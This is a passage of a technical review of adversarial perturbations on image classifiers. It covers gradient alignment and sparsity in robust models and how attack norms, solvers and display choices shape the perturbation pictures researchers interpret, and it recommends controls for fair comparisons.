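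They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a direct penalty on gradient size. With all three methods, alignment rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level of robustness and then declined. It also declined in the most robust networks they trained on a small-image version of ImageNet. The correlation that Ganz and colleagues report may therefore hold only up to the peak.

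The explanation offered by Srinivas and colleagues starts from the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Making a dog's ears slightly longer moves along the surface, and adding static moves off it. A gradient $g$ splits into two perpendicular parts, $g_{\text{on}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$, so a penalty on its squared length splits as well:

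$$\lambda\|g\|_2^2=\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$$

The network needs $g_{\text{on}}$ to tell natural images apart, but $g_{\text{off}}$ can shrink with little loss of accuracy. A moderate penalty should mostly remove the off-manifold part and leave a gradient that looks like a natural change to the image. A heavier penalty also shrinks $g_{\text{on}}$, and the network stops responding to the features that distinguish the classes.

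As they increased the penalty, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Once on-manifold sensitivity fell too, accuracy dropped steeply. This fits the claim by Menn and colleagues that robust training removes noise from the gradient, with the addition that past some point the training removes features as well.

The measure does not match the theory exactly, because an ideal classifier's gradient would in theory cover only the parts of an image that indicate its class, while the diffusion model's estimate also covers the background. A network that correctly ignores the lawn behind a dog could therefore get a lower similarity score. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is only a proxy.

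Aligned gradients also don't guarantee that all the images a robust model accepts look natural. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a model's "perceptual manifold", the model's counterpart of the natural-image surface. The overlap was no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This is compatible with aligned gradients because it compares whole spaces rather than the gradient at a particular photograph. A robust model might respond sensibly to small changes near a photo of a dog and still accept many images that don't look like anything.

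### Why L-infinity training favours sparse gradients

Penalties on the gradient matter here because adversarial training contains one implicitly. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear:

$$J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+g^\top\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x J(x,y)$$

As in the linear sum of Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst $\delta$ under an L-infinity limit gives every entry the size $\epsilon$ and the sign of $g_i$, which adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ per input value:

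$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| = J(x,y)+\epsilon\|g\|_1$$

To first order, L-infinity adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient $g$. Under an L2 limit of $\epsilon$, the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss points along $g$, and the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|g\|_2$.

The L1 and L2 penalties favour different gradients. Suppose a linear classifier has two input values, the first differing by 1 between two classes and the second by 0.5, and its score has to differ by 1 between the classes. Weights of (1, 0) achieve this with an L1 norm of 1, and weights of (0.8, 0.4) achieve it with an L1 norm of 1.2 but a smaller L2 norm (0.89 instead of 1). An L1 penalty therefore favours (1, 0), which leaves out the weaker value, while an L2 penalty favours (0.8, 0.4), which uses both.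 So L2 training should fill the gaps in an outline by spreading weight over everything informative, but L-infinity training should leave only the strongest parts.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer. As the training data and the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, a method closely related to adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The theorem does not cover deep networks, so they tested those experimentally.

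They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different L-infinity budgets, and did the same for ready-made ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more entries below any fixed threshold. Neither measure settles the matter, because dividing a whole gradient by ten would improve both without changing the picture. They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which is unaffected by scale:

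$$\frac{\sqrt{d}-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

With $d$ input values, the Hoyer sparsity is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries have the same magnitude. It also rose with the L-infinity budget. L2 adversarial training lowered the L1 norm but did not raise the Hoyer sparsity, which fell slightly at larger budgets. Weight decay had little effect on the sparsity. This is good evidence for the derivation, because L2 training also makes networks robust but does not produce the sparsity expected from the L1 penalty.

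The gradients are only approximately sparse. Very few entries are exactly zero, but most are extremely close to it.

### A brain model's perturbations and the problem of size

The most detailed recent comparison of standard and robust models is a neuroscience study, *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025). It tests models that predict how strongly parts of the human visual system respond to a photograph. Each model applies a linear formula, fitted to brain scans, to the activations of an image network. The scans recorded four people's responses to 1,000 photographs, in regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. McNeal and Ratan Murty used 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, and attacked each model to raise or lower its predicted response.

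They first gave every attack the same L2 budget of 5, which a pilot experiment suggested was too small for people to notice. Attacks on standard models changed their predictions drastically, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The perturbations from standard models looked like noise and had little effect on other models. Attacks on robust models barely changed their predictions.

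The researchers then fixed the change in the prediction and let the budget vary. Robust models needed much larger perturbations, and these made visible, sensible changes. Attacks on the face region's model made photographs look more like faces or less like them, and attacks on the scene region's model turned people into background or blurred away parts of the scene. Attacks on standard models hardly changed the images, even for BLIP2, the most robust of them.

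But size alone could produce much of this visible difference. To first order, an L2 attack needs a perturbation of size $r/\|g\|_2$ to change a prediction by $r$, where $g$ is the prediction's gradient with respect to the image. Suppose the gradient's length is 10 in a standard model and 0.5 in a robust one, and the attack has to change the prediction by 5. The perturbation sizes are then 0.5 and 10. In a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about a third of a brightness step per value for the standard model and about 6.6 steps for the robust one. Even if both perturbations depicted the same face, a viewer could see it only in the robust model's image. McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that their altered images from standard models are uninformative for this reason.

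In their transfer tests, perturbations from robust models changed the predictions of other models more than noise of equal size did. This was true to some extent even for standard models, which therefore seem to respond to some of the features that robust models use. But the directions to which standard models were most sensitive overlapped only modestly with those of robust models. These results partly support Menn and colleagues, since standard models appear to use recognisable features, but an attack that minimises the size of the change mostly moves the input in other directions.

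The study made no new brain recordings, so it is still unknown whether these images would change real responses as the models predict. However, earlier experiments that it cites influenced people's judgements with images from robust models.

### What a comparison at equal size shows

A fairer comparison gives both kinds of network the same budget and displays the perturbations at the same contrast. Kaur and colleagues came close to this when they attacked an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and a smoothed one with an L2 budget of 40, or about 26 brightness steps per value on a 224 by 224 image. The attacks on both robust networks produced features of the target class. The attack on the ordinary network produced no coherent features, although the perturbation was just as large.

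Perturbation size alone therefore can't explain the difference. A budget of 40 equals 10,200 on the brightness scale that Akhtar and colleagues used, and they saw recognisable patterns in perturbations of ordinary networks at only 3,600 to 7,400. Each of their perturbations had to work on many photographs at once, which suggests that, for ordinary networks, this constraint does more than a bigger budget to produce recognisable patterns.

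Larger perturbations cannot explain the robust models' clearer input gradients either, because gradients describe infinitely small changes and researchers rescale them for display.

Perturbation size could still matter within a robust model. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so once a horse has faint stripes, the next gradient may sharpen them. A perturbation with a budget of 40 could then be much clearer than one with a budget of 3, even after the smaller one is amplified. To test this, one could make perturbations of several sizes from robust and ordinary networks, display them at equal contrast and ask people who don't know the target class to name it. Recording how much each perturbation changes the network's output would also show whether an ordinary network's perturbations are always unreadable or only become so when the attack goes far beyond what it needed to change the label.

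### Sparse, smooth or recognisable

Studies of robust gradients often treat sparsity, smoothness and recognisability as one improvement, but a gradient can improve on one measure without improving on the others. Shuffling a gradient's pixels destroys any picture in it but leaves its Hoyer sparsity unchanged. In a small test on images of frogs and ships, Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity from about 0.12 to 0.20. Gaussian noise would score about 0.21 on images of that size.

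Recognisable gradients need not be unusually sparse. L2 adversarial training left Hoyer sparsity roughly unchanged, yet Srinivas and colleagues found better alignment with it and with other methods, and Santurkar and colleagues used L2-trained models to generate convincing zebras. The L1 penalty can explain why L-infinity training produces gradients with a few strong lines on a faint background, but not why those lines form a recognisable object such as a bird.

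Smoothness is a better candidate for what robust training methods have in common. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses adversarially trained networks to make natural-looking changes to images, attributes the networks' usefulness partly to their suppression of fine, high-frequency detail. But a smooth perturbation may be only a blotchy cloud that depicts nothing. LPIPS may also give smooth gradients better scores, since a gradient without static probably looks more like a diffusion model's estimate regardless of what it shows. The decline at high robustness suggests that the measure captures more than smoothness, at least if the most heavily penalised networks also have the smoothest gradients.

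The term "human-aligned" is similarly broad. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a large comparison of vision models, found that different forms of alignment with human perception affect robustness differently. A model can score well on one form even if nobody can recognize an object in its gradients.

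## How the choice of attack shapes the picture

The comparisons of standard and robust models changed the network and kept the attack roughly the same. Perturbations also look different when we attack one network in several ways, and the attacks must cause this difference because nothing else changes. A linear classifier shows most easily how large this effect can be, because we can calculate its smallest perturbations exactly.

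### One linear classifier, three perturbations

Suppose an image has four values and a classifier gives it the score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, with weights $w=(4,2,1,1)$. The score is 2, and the label changes when it reaches zero. The attack therefore needs a perturbation with

$$4\delta_1+2\delta_2+\delta_3+\delta_4=-2$$

Many perturbations satisfy this, and the norm determines which of them is smallest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the solutions for the L2 and L-infinity norms:

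$$\delta_{2}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\infty}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Under the L1 norm, the cheapest solution puts the whole change on the value with the largest weight.

| Norm to minimise | Perturbation | Its L1 norm | Its L2 norm | Its L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.36, −0.18, −0.09, −0.09) | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| L-infinity | (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
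| L1 | (−0.50, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The L2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, with the signs reversed. Because L2 squares each change, large changes add disproportionately to the norm, so it is more efficient to spread the change across all four values. Under L-infinity, once one value has changed by 0.25, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm on any value, and it lowers the score most on the first.

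The L-infinity and L1 perturbations have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, although they come from the same classifier. With $n$ values, the similarity between a perturbation that changes every value equally and one that changes a single value is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Anyone who measured a similarity that low would probably conclude that the two perturbations were unrelated.

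Different classifiers can also have the same smallest perturbation. With weights of (1, 1, 1, 5) and the same score, the smallest L-infinity perturbation is again −0.25 everywhere, because it depends only on the signs of the weights and the sum of their sizes. With weights of (4, −3, 3, 3), the smallest L1 perturbation is again −0.5 on the first value. Only the L2 perturbation preserves the relative sizes of all the weights.

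The L2 and L-infinity perturbations of a linear classifier have a similarity of $\|w\|_1/(\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2)$. That is 0.85 here, and about 0.80 for many normally distributed weights with mean zero. The similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 that Menn and colleagues measured between BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are much lower, so the norm is probably not the only reason those perturbations differ. The attacks also have different objectives, follow different gradients and stop at different points.

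### The rule behind each attack

Fast gradient sign adds

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Every value whose gradient isn't exactly zero moves by $\epsilon$, so the perturbation is equally strong throughout. Each pixel in a colour image has three values that each go up or down, so at full contrast it shows one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. This gives the picture a harsh coloured speckle whatever the network has learned. Shapes can appear only through the arrangement of the signs.

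Iterative gradient sign repeats a smaller step of size $\alpha$:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x+\delta_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon$ keeps every entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the attack takes ten steps of 0.002. An entry whose gradient is positive at every step ends at 0.02, and one whose gradient is positive at five steps and negative at five ends at 0. The resulting intermediate shades reflect how consistent the gradient's sign was, not how large the gradient was.

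DeepFool compares the original class $y$ with every other class $k$. It computes the difference in score, $f'_k=Z(x)_k-Z(x)_y$, and the gradient of that difference, $w'_k$. It then picks the class $l$ for which $|f'_l|/\|w'_l\|_2$ is smallest and takes the step

$$r=\frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\,w'_l$$

DeepFool steps toward the nearest class boundary, recomputing the step each time, until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Each step follows $w'_l$, the gradient of the nearest class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score. The steps keep the varying magnitudes of these gradients, so the perturbation is stronger in some places than in others. Any pattern that raises both scores equally cancels in $w'_l$. If the nearest class to "great white shark" is another shark, the features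 that all sharks share should mostly be absent from the perturbation.

Versions of the same attack can produce different textures. DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which uses $\mathrm{sign}(w'_l)$ and so starts with the same kind of uniform speckle as fast gradient sign.

Carlini-Wagner, in its targeted L2 version, solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

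The constant $c$ balances the perturbation's size against the attack's success, and $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the attack must go. For the four-value classifier with $\kappa=0$ and a large enough $c$, the solution is the graded L2 perturbation in the table. A larger $\kappa$ only scales it up. In a deep network, a larger $\kappa$ takes the attack further from the photograph, where the gradients may differ, so the perturbation's pattern can change as well as its size.

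Carlini and Wagner keep each altered value $x$ between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\tfrac12(\tanh u+1)$ and searching over $u$. The rate at which $x$ changes with $u$ is $2x(1-x)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but 0.04 for a nearly black value of 0.02. Equal steps in $u$ therefore move the mid-grey value about 13 times as fast as the nearly black one at first. If the solver stops early, the perturbation may carry a trace of the photograph's brightness that is unrelated to the features the network uses.

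The elastic-net attack adds an L1 term to the same objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot g(x+\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where $g$ is the Carlini-Wagner penalty. After each gradient step, the solver moves every entry of $\delta$ towards zero by $\beta$ and sets entries smaller than $\beta$ to exactly zero. On the four-value classifier, $\beta=2/7$ gives (−0.43, −0.14, 0, 0). The weak values disappear and the strong ones remain graded, so in a photograph one would expect scattered islands of change on an empty background.

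Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, minimise the L1 norm while keeping every value within its valid range. Their attack runs L2 DeepFool to find a point $x_B$ on the boundary and treats the boundary there as flat, with perpendicular direction $w$. It then changes one value at a time, starting with the largest weight:

$$r_d=\frac{|w^\top(x-x_B)|}{|w_d|}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_d)$$

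If that value reaches black or white before the image reaches the boundary, the attack moves on to the value with the next largest weight. Suppose the first value in the four-value example is only 0.2 above black. Lowering it by 0.2 reduces the score by 0.8, and removing the remaining 1.2 requires lowering the second value by 0.6. The perturbation is now (−0.2, −0.6, 0, 0), so its largest entry is the second, even though the first value has the largest weight. A SparseFool picture consists of isolated, often saturated dots, and their positions depend partly on how far each value in the photograph can change before it reaches black or white.

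The valid range of pixel values matters much more for sparse attacks than for dense ones. Modas and colleagues found that the L1 version of DeepFool fooled VGG-16 almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. When they clipped the altered images to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%. A picture of the unclipped perturbation would therefore show changes that no real image could contain.

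### How far solvers fall short

On a deep network, a minimal-norm solver gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Scionis and colleagues therefore run several solvers, restart them from random points and aim some runs at the nine most likely wrong classes. For each image, they keep the smallest perturbation found across all runs.

They score a set of attacks by how close its results come to the best results from their whole pool of attacks. On models they had not used to choose the attacks, their largest sets scored above 98% for every norm. Because the score is relative to the pool, it doesn't account for smaller perturbations that every attack failed to find. It also measures only size, and perturbations of almost the same size can look completely different.

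For example, if the weights are changed to (4, 3.9, 1, 1), the smallest L1 perturbation is still −0.5 on the first value. Changing only the second value requires −0.513, which is just 2.6% larger, but the two perturbations have a cosine similarity of zero. Under the L2 norm, a perturbation that is slightly larger than necessary stays closer to the smallest one. But if a solver's L2 perturbation reaches the boundary of a linear classifier and is 10% longer than necessary, 17% of its squared length lies in directions that don't affect the score.

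Results also depend on the software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors. Many implementations return the last image they tried, which isn't necessarily the best one. A caption that names only the attack therefore doesn't fully specify how the picture was made.

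*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an attack can succeed with very different patterns. L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. The researchers kept the total L1 budget the same but capped how much any single value could change. In 18 combinations of attack, standard network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original success rate.

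To rule out that the capped attacks simply used less of the budget, they reran the uncapped attack on the same images with the L1 norm that the capped attack had used. They measured spread as $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals the number of changed values when all the changes are equally large. For an L1 version of PGD against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the medians were as follows:

| | Without a cap | With a cap of 4/255 |
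|---|---|---|
| Largest single change, in brightness steps | 117 | 4 |
| Spread, in equivalent number of values | 215 | 1,770 |

The uncapped attack still succeeded on 97% of these images. With the same network, photograph and L1 norm, an attack can produce either a few obvious dots or a faint speckle about eight times as widespread. The dots alone don't show that the network depends on a few critical pixels.

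The faint speckle also isn't a clipped version of the dots, because the attack has to find other values to change when the size of each change is capped. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a minimal-norm L1 attack, clipping the finished perturbation to 16/255 left a success rate of 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when the attack respected the cap throughout its search.

Another of their results shows solver error. On a vision transformer, the uncapped attack succeeded on 63.5% of images, while the version capped at 32/255 succeeded on 78.8%. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some that work.

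The model matters too. On two classifiers trained against L-infinity attacks, the L1 version of PGD needed large changes, and every cap on their size that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced its success by more than 5%. But on the ImageNet classifier, a different L1 attack remained effective under a cap of 4/255, so the need for large changes depends on both the model and the attack.

Some of the changes an attack makes to a picture may also be unnecessary. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, started with perturbations from an attack that uses only a model's predicted labels. They switched off random parts to learn which ones the attack didn't need, and set those to zero. On handwritten digits, this left 47% of the pixels unchanged and reduced the perturbation's L2 norm. The original attack starts from random directions, so some of the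 noise it produces may be left over from the start rather than something the network responds to.

### How display changes the impression

Shirian and colleagues amplify their perturbations 16 times in one figure and 8 times in another. Amplification strong enough to show faint changes hides the differences between strong ones. Against a mid-grey background, a factor of 16 turns every change above about 8 brightness steps into pure black or white. The median uncapped peak in the table is 29 times as large as the median capped peak, but at this factor it would look only twice as far from grey.

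Scaling each perturbation to its own maximum creates the opposite problem. A perturbation that is invisible at normal contrast then looks as strong as one that visibly damages the photograph. One extreme value can also push the other values towards grey, making the perturbation look sparser than it is.

Taking absolute values removes the signs. Suppose an attack adds random changes of ±0.02 inside the outline of a dog and ±0.005 outside it. If we blur the signed perturbation, the positive and negative changes cancel and little remains. If we take absolute values before blurring, a bright silhouette of a dog appears, because the changes are larger on the dog, but nothing in the perturbation itself is recognisable. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, so the same procedure would give an almost blank image even if the signs formed a picture.

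Colour scaling can also create or remove patterns. If the red values vary by ±0.02 and the blue ones by ±0.005, scaling them together gives a mostly red and cyan picture, while scaling each channel separately makes blue look as strong as red. A display that subtracts each channel's average would erase a uniform blue tint, such as the one in Nakkiran's example of turning a dog into a "plane".

The choice of examples also matters. Suppose 2% of pictures of pure noise happen to look a bit like something. Someone who makes 200 of them can expect four that do, which is enough to fill a figure. A few striking pictures are therefore weak evidence unless the researchers chose the photographs before seeing the perturbations.

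### A comparison of five attacks with similarity maps

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, compared attacks on MobileNetV2, a small ImageNet network. Their own attack limits the loss of structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. They computed an SSIM map for each altered photograph and marked pixels as perturbed where similarity had dropped by more than 0.11. They then checked how many marked pixels fell inside the region a class activation map highlighted most strongly.

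| Attack and its limit | Pixels marked as perturbed | Share of these inside the highlighted region |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 0.5 | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| Single L2 gradient step, 100 | 66.8% | 19.8% |
| L-infinity PGD, 0.03 | 32.2% | 13.3% |
| L2 PGD, 5 | 30.2% | 16.7% |
| Fast version of the SSIM attack, 0.005 | 4.5% | 35.8% |

Pochimireddy and colleagues conclude that perturbations become semantically meaningful when the attack takes perception into account, and the table does show a difference. Fast gradient sign marks almost every pixel, so its 16.1% is roughly the share of the image that the highlighted region covers, which is also what marking pixels at random would score. The SSIM attack scores about twice that, and the two PGD attacks score no better than random marking.

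But the attacks' perturbations differ greatly in size. The researchers set each limit so that nearly every image fooled the network, which gave fast gradient sign a limit about 17 times that of L-infinity PGD. They also note that the fast SSIM attack is very similar to an L2 gradient step. Solving their constraint gives a step of about 0.7% of the photograph's contrast (the L2 norm of the photograph after subtracting its mean). For a typical photograph on a 0-to-1 scale, that is an L2 norm of roughly 0.5, compared with limits of 5 and 100 for the other L2 attacks. The SSIM attack repeats this step, so the total can be larger, but it stops as soon as the label changes. Its map may look more focused simply because only the strongest parts of a small perturbation cross the threshold.

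The map itself also treats regions unequally. If speckle with variance $v$ is unrelated to a patch whose own variance is $s^2$, similarity drops by about

$$\frac{v}{2s^2+v+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant, usually 0.0009 on a 0-to-1 scale. Speckle of ±0.02 lowers the similarity by 0.27 in a smooth patch with a standard deviation of 0.01, but by only 0.005 in a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2. At the threshold of 0.11, the same speckle counts as a perturbation in the sky and not in a dog's fur. This may be why L-infinity PGD scored below the baseline.

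In the paper's supplement, the researchers instead searched for the smallest limit at which each iterative attack worked on handwritten digits, and displayed absolute differences. As they increased the number of steps from 10 to 70, L2 PGD's changes became more concentrated around the digit. An ordinary L2 attack can also look more focused when its limit is small and it runs for more steps, even without a term for perception in its objective.

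Perturbation size may not fully explain the differences between attacks, because the SSIM attack also fooled the network more often than the others at the same average pixel error (almost 100% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 74% for L2 PGD). However, the SSIM attack can change difficult photographs more than easy ones, while PGD has the same limit for every photograph. The paper doesn't report how well the perturbations match the highlighted regions at equal size.

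### A mechanism inferred from an amplified X-ray

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) attacked a network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. A one-step gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 0.021 reduced its accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%. When they amplified the perturbations tenfold, they saw noise "concentrated in anatomically informative regions". From this they inferred that the attack works by selectively disrupting the textures that identify COVID-19.

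They cite the fast gradient sign formula for the attack and describe the limit as the largest change to any pixel. If they used that version, the attack changed nearly every value by exactly 0.021 before clipping, so the change could not have been stronger over the lungs. The pattern of signs might still have a more noticeable texture there.

Clipping could also make the perturbation resemble the original image, so Menn and colleagues left it out. X-rays often have black areas outside the body, and clipping would cancel any darkening of those areas, making the perturbation look emptier there than over the chest.

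Gabriel and Yusuf report no measurements by region, although their dataset includes outlines of the lungs and infected areas. They could have applied the perturbation only inside the lungs, then only outside, and compared the drops in accuracy. Menn and colleagues did something similar with hand-drawn outlines of objects. Without such a test, the amplified picture can only suggest a mechanism.

### Controls for a side-by-side comparison

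A fair comparison starts with the same network, photograph and wrong label. Matching the label is harder with DeepFool because it has no targeted version (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). One solution is to run DeepFool first and then aim the other attacks at the label it reached. Otherwise, one picture may show a change towards "turtle" and the other towards "submarine".

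No single setting makes attacks with different norms equally large, as the four-value example shows. Researchers could instead stop every attack when it has changed the difference between the two class scores by the same amount, and report all four norms of each perturbation. They could also rerun the attacks at equal L2 norm to see whether the pattern changes once an attack goes past the decision boundary.

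Researchers should also run each attack several times from different starting points, increasing the number of steps until its picture stops changing. Two different attacks can't be expected to match more closely than two runs of the same attack. If two runs of Carlini-Wagner have a cosine similarity of only 0.3, a similarity of 0.3 between Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool doesn't show that the attacks differ.

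One can separate the effect of the norm from that of the search by taking the sign of every value in a DeepFool perturbation and comparing the result with an iterative gradient sign perturbation. If this makes the two much more similar, they differed mostly in how the attacks distribute a change across pixels. If they remain very different, the attacks followed different gradients.

To tell whether a pattern comes from the model, researchers need to run every attack on every network, including one with random weights. If the pattern appears under all the attacks on one trained network but not on the other networks, it is probably a property of that network. If it appears whenever a particular attack is used, even on the untrained network, it more likely comes from the attack or the photograph.

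All the pictures should use one fixed scale with mid-grey for zero, and the caption should state how many values the scale cuts off. Readers need both a signed picture, which shows whether each pixel value rose or fell, and a map of absolute values, which shows only how much it changed. Each perturbation should appear next to a copy with its pixels shuffled, which has the same norms and range of colours but no spatial structure. The photographs should be a random sample drawn before anyone runs the attacks.

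## Whether perturbations that fall on the object are thereby meaningful

Some attacks leave most of a photograph unchanged, and the areas they change often lie on the object. Several papers take this as a sign that the perturbation is meaningful. The StrAttack paper by Xu and colleagues gives the most detailed version of this argument, and later designers of sparse attacks have borrowed either its reasoning or its way of measuring how well the perturbation matches the object.

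### How StrAttack concentrates its changes

StrAttack divides the image into square blocks. On ImageNet, each block covers 13 by 13 pixels in all three colour channels, so a 299 by 299 image has 529 blocks of 507 values each. The attack then adds one term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ f(x+\delta,t)+\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2+\tau\sum_{G}\|\delta_G\|_2$$

Here $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner penalty for not reaching the target class $t$, $\delta_G$ is the part of the perturbation in block $G$, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ set the weight of each term. StrAttack also limits how much any single value may change.

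The perturbation is sparse because the norms in the last sum are not squared. Squaring gives very small changes almost no penalty, so Carlini-Wagner's objective improves with at least a tiny change wherever the gradient is not zero. The unsquared penalty grows by $\tau$ per unit of length from the start. A block stays at exactly zero if its effect on the scores would improve the objective by less than that, while a block that does change can change in all 507 values.

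Xu and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs with nine random target classes each. Both attacks always succeeded, and their perturbations had these average sizes:

| Measure | Carlini-Wagner | StrAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed (of 268,203) | 263,140 | 52,328 |
| L1 norm | 198 | 152 |
| L2 norm | 0.679 | 1.06 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.03 | 0.075 |

StrAttack changed about 20% of the values, compared with about 98% for Carlini-Wagner, but its perturbation had a 56% larger L2 norm and its largest single change was 2.5 times as big.

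The number of changed values somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The average change is 0.19 brightness steps for Carlini-Wagner and 0.74 for StrAttack (the L1 norm divided by the number of changed values). Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the image would erase many of the Carlini-Wagner changes.

### Cutting a perturbation down after the fact

To find out whether those tiny changes matter, Xu and colleagues set the smallest entries of each Carlini-Wagner perturbation to zero until it changed as few values as StrAttack's. Only 6.7% of the images still fooled the network, though Xu and colleagues do not say which of their three datasets this figure comes from. They contrast this with StrAttack, which in their view perturbs only the most important regions.

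But a Carlini-Wagner image normally lies just across the boundary between two labels. On a linear classifier, removing any part of the perturbation that helps the target label, however small, would push the image back over the boundary. One would therefore expect a low survival rate even if the deleted changes had very little effect.

Xu and colleagues also deleted the smallest entries of StrAttack's perturbations. They then re-optimized the values at the remaining positions so that those values could grow to compensate, which they did not do for Carlini-Wagner. Even so, the attack worked again for only 73% of the perturbations.

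Their follow-up study gives Carlini-Wagner the same chance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how much each block of a finished perturbation contributed to the change in the scores. They discarded the least important blocks, up to 30% of the total contribution, and reran each attack on the blocks that were left. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the averages were:

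| Attack | Values changed, before and after | L2 norm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,123 → 22,495 | 0.650 → 0.673 |
| Elastic-net | 69,677 → 18,855 | 1.289 → 1.107 |
| StrAttack | 27,873 → 15,967 | 1.174 → 0.985 |

All the rerun attacks succeeded. Carlini-Wagner changed over 90% fewer values than it had originally, with a 4% larger L2 norm, and it changed fewer values than the original StrAttack did. So the original perturbation needed the faint changes across the rest of the image, but the attack could succeed without them. The result also weakens the claim that StrAttack finds the minimal region an attack needs, because a different attack succeeded by changing a similar number of values with a much smaller L2 norm.

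### The interpretability score and its baseline

Xu and colleagues needed a number for how well a perturbation's location matches a saliency map. They turn the map into a mask $B$, which is 1 where the map exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and define the interpretability score as

$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta)=\frac{\|B\circ\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two position by position. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the mask and 0 if none of it does. With class activation maps as the judge, the average over 500 ImageNet examples was 0.65 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.77 for StrAttack.

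These scores are ratios of L2 norms, so they make the share of the perturbation inside the mask look larger than it is. Squaring a score gives the fraction of the perturbation's energy (its squared L2 norm) inside the mask, about 42% for Carlini-Wagner and 59% for StrAttack. The rest, more than half for Carlini-Wagner and about two fifths for StrAttack, lies outside the region the map highlights. These percentages are approximate because they come from squaring the average score rather than averaging the squared scores.

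A perturbation that is equally strong everywhere still scores $\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the fraction of positions the mask covers. If the mask covers the top 30% of positions, the score is 0.55.

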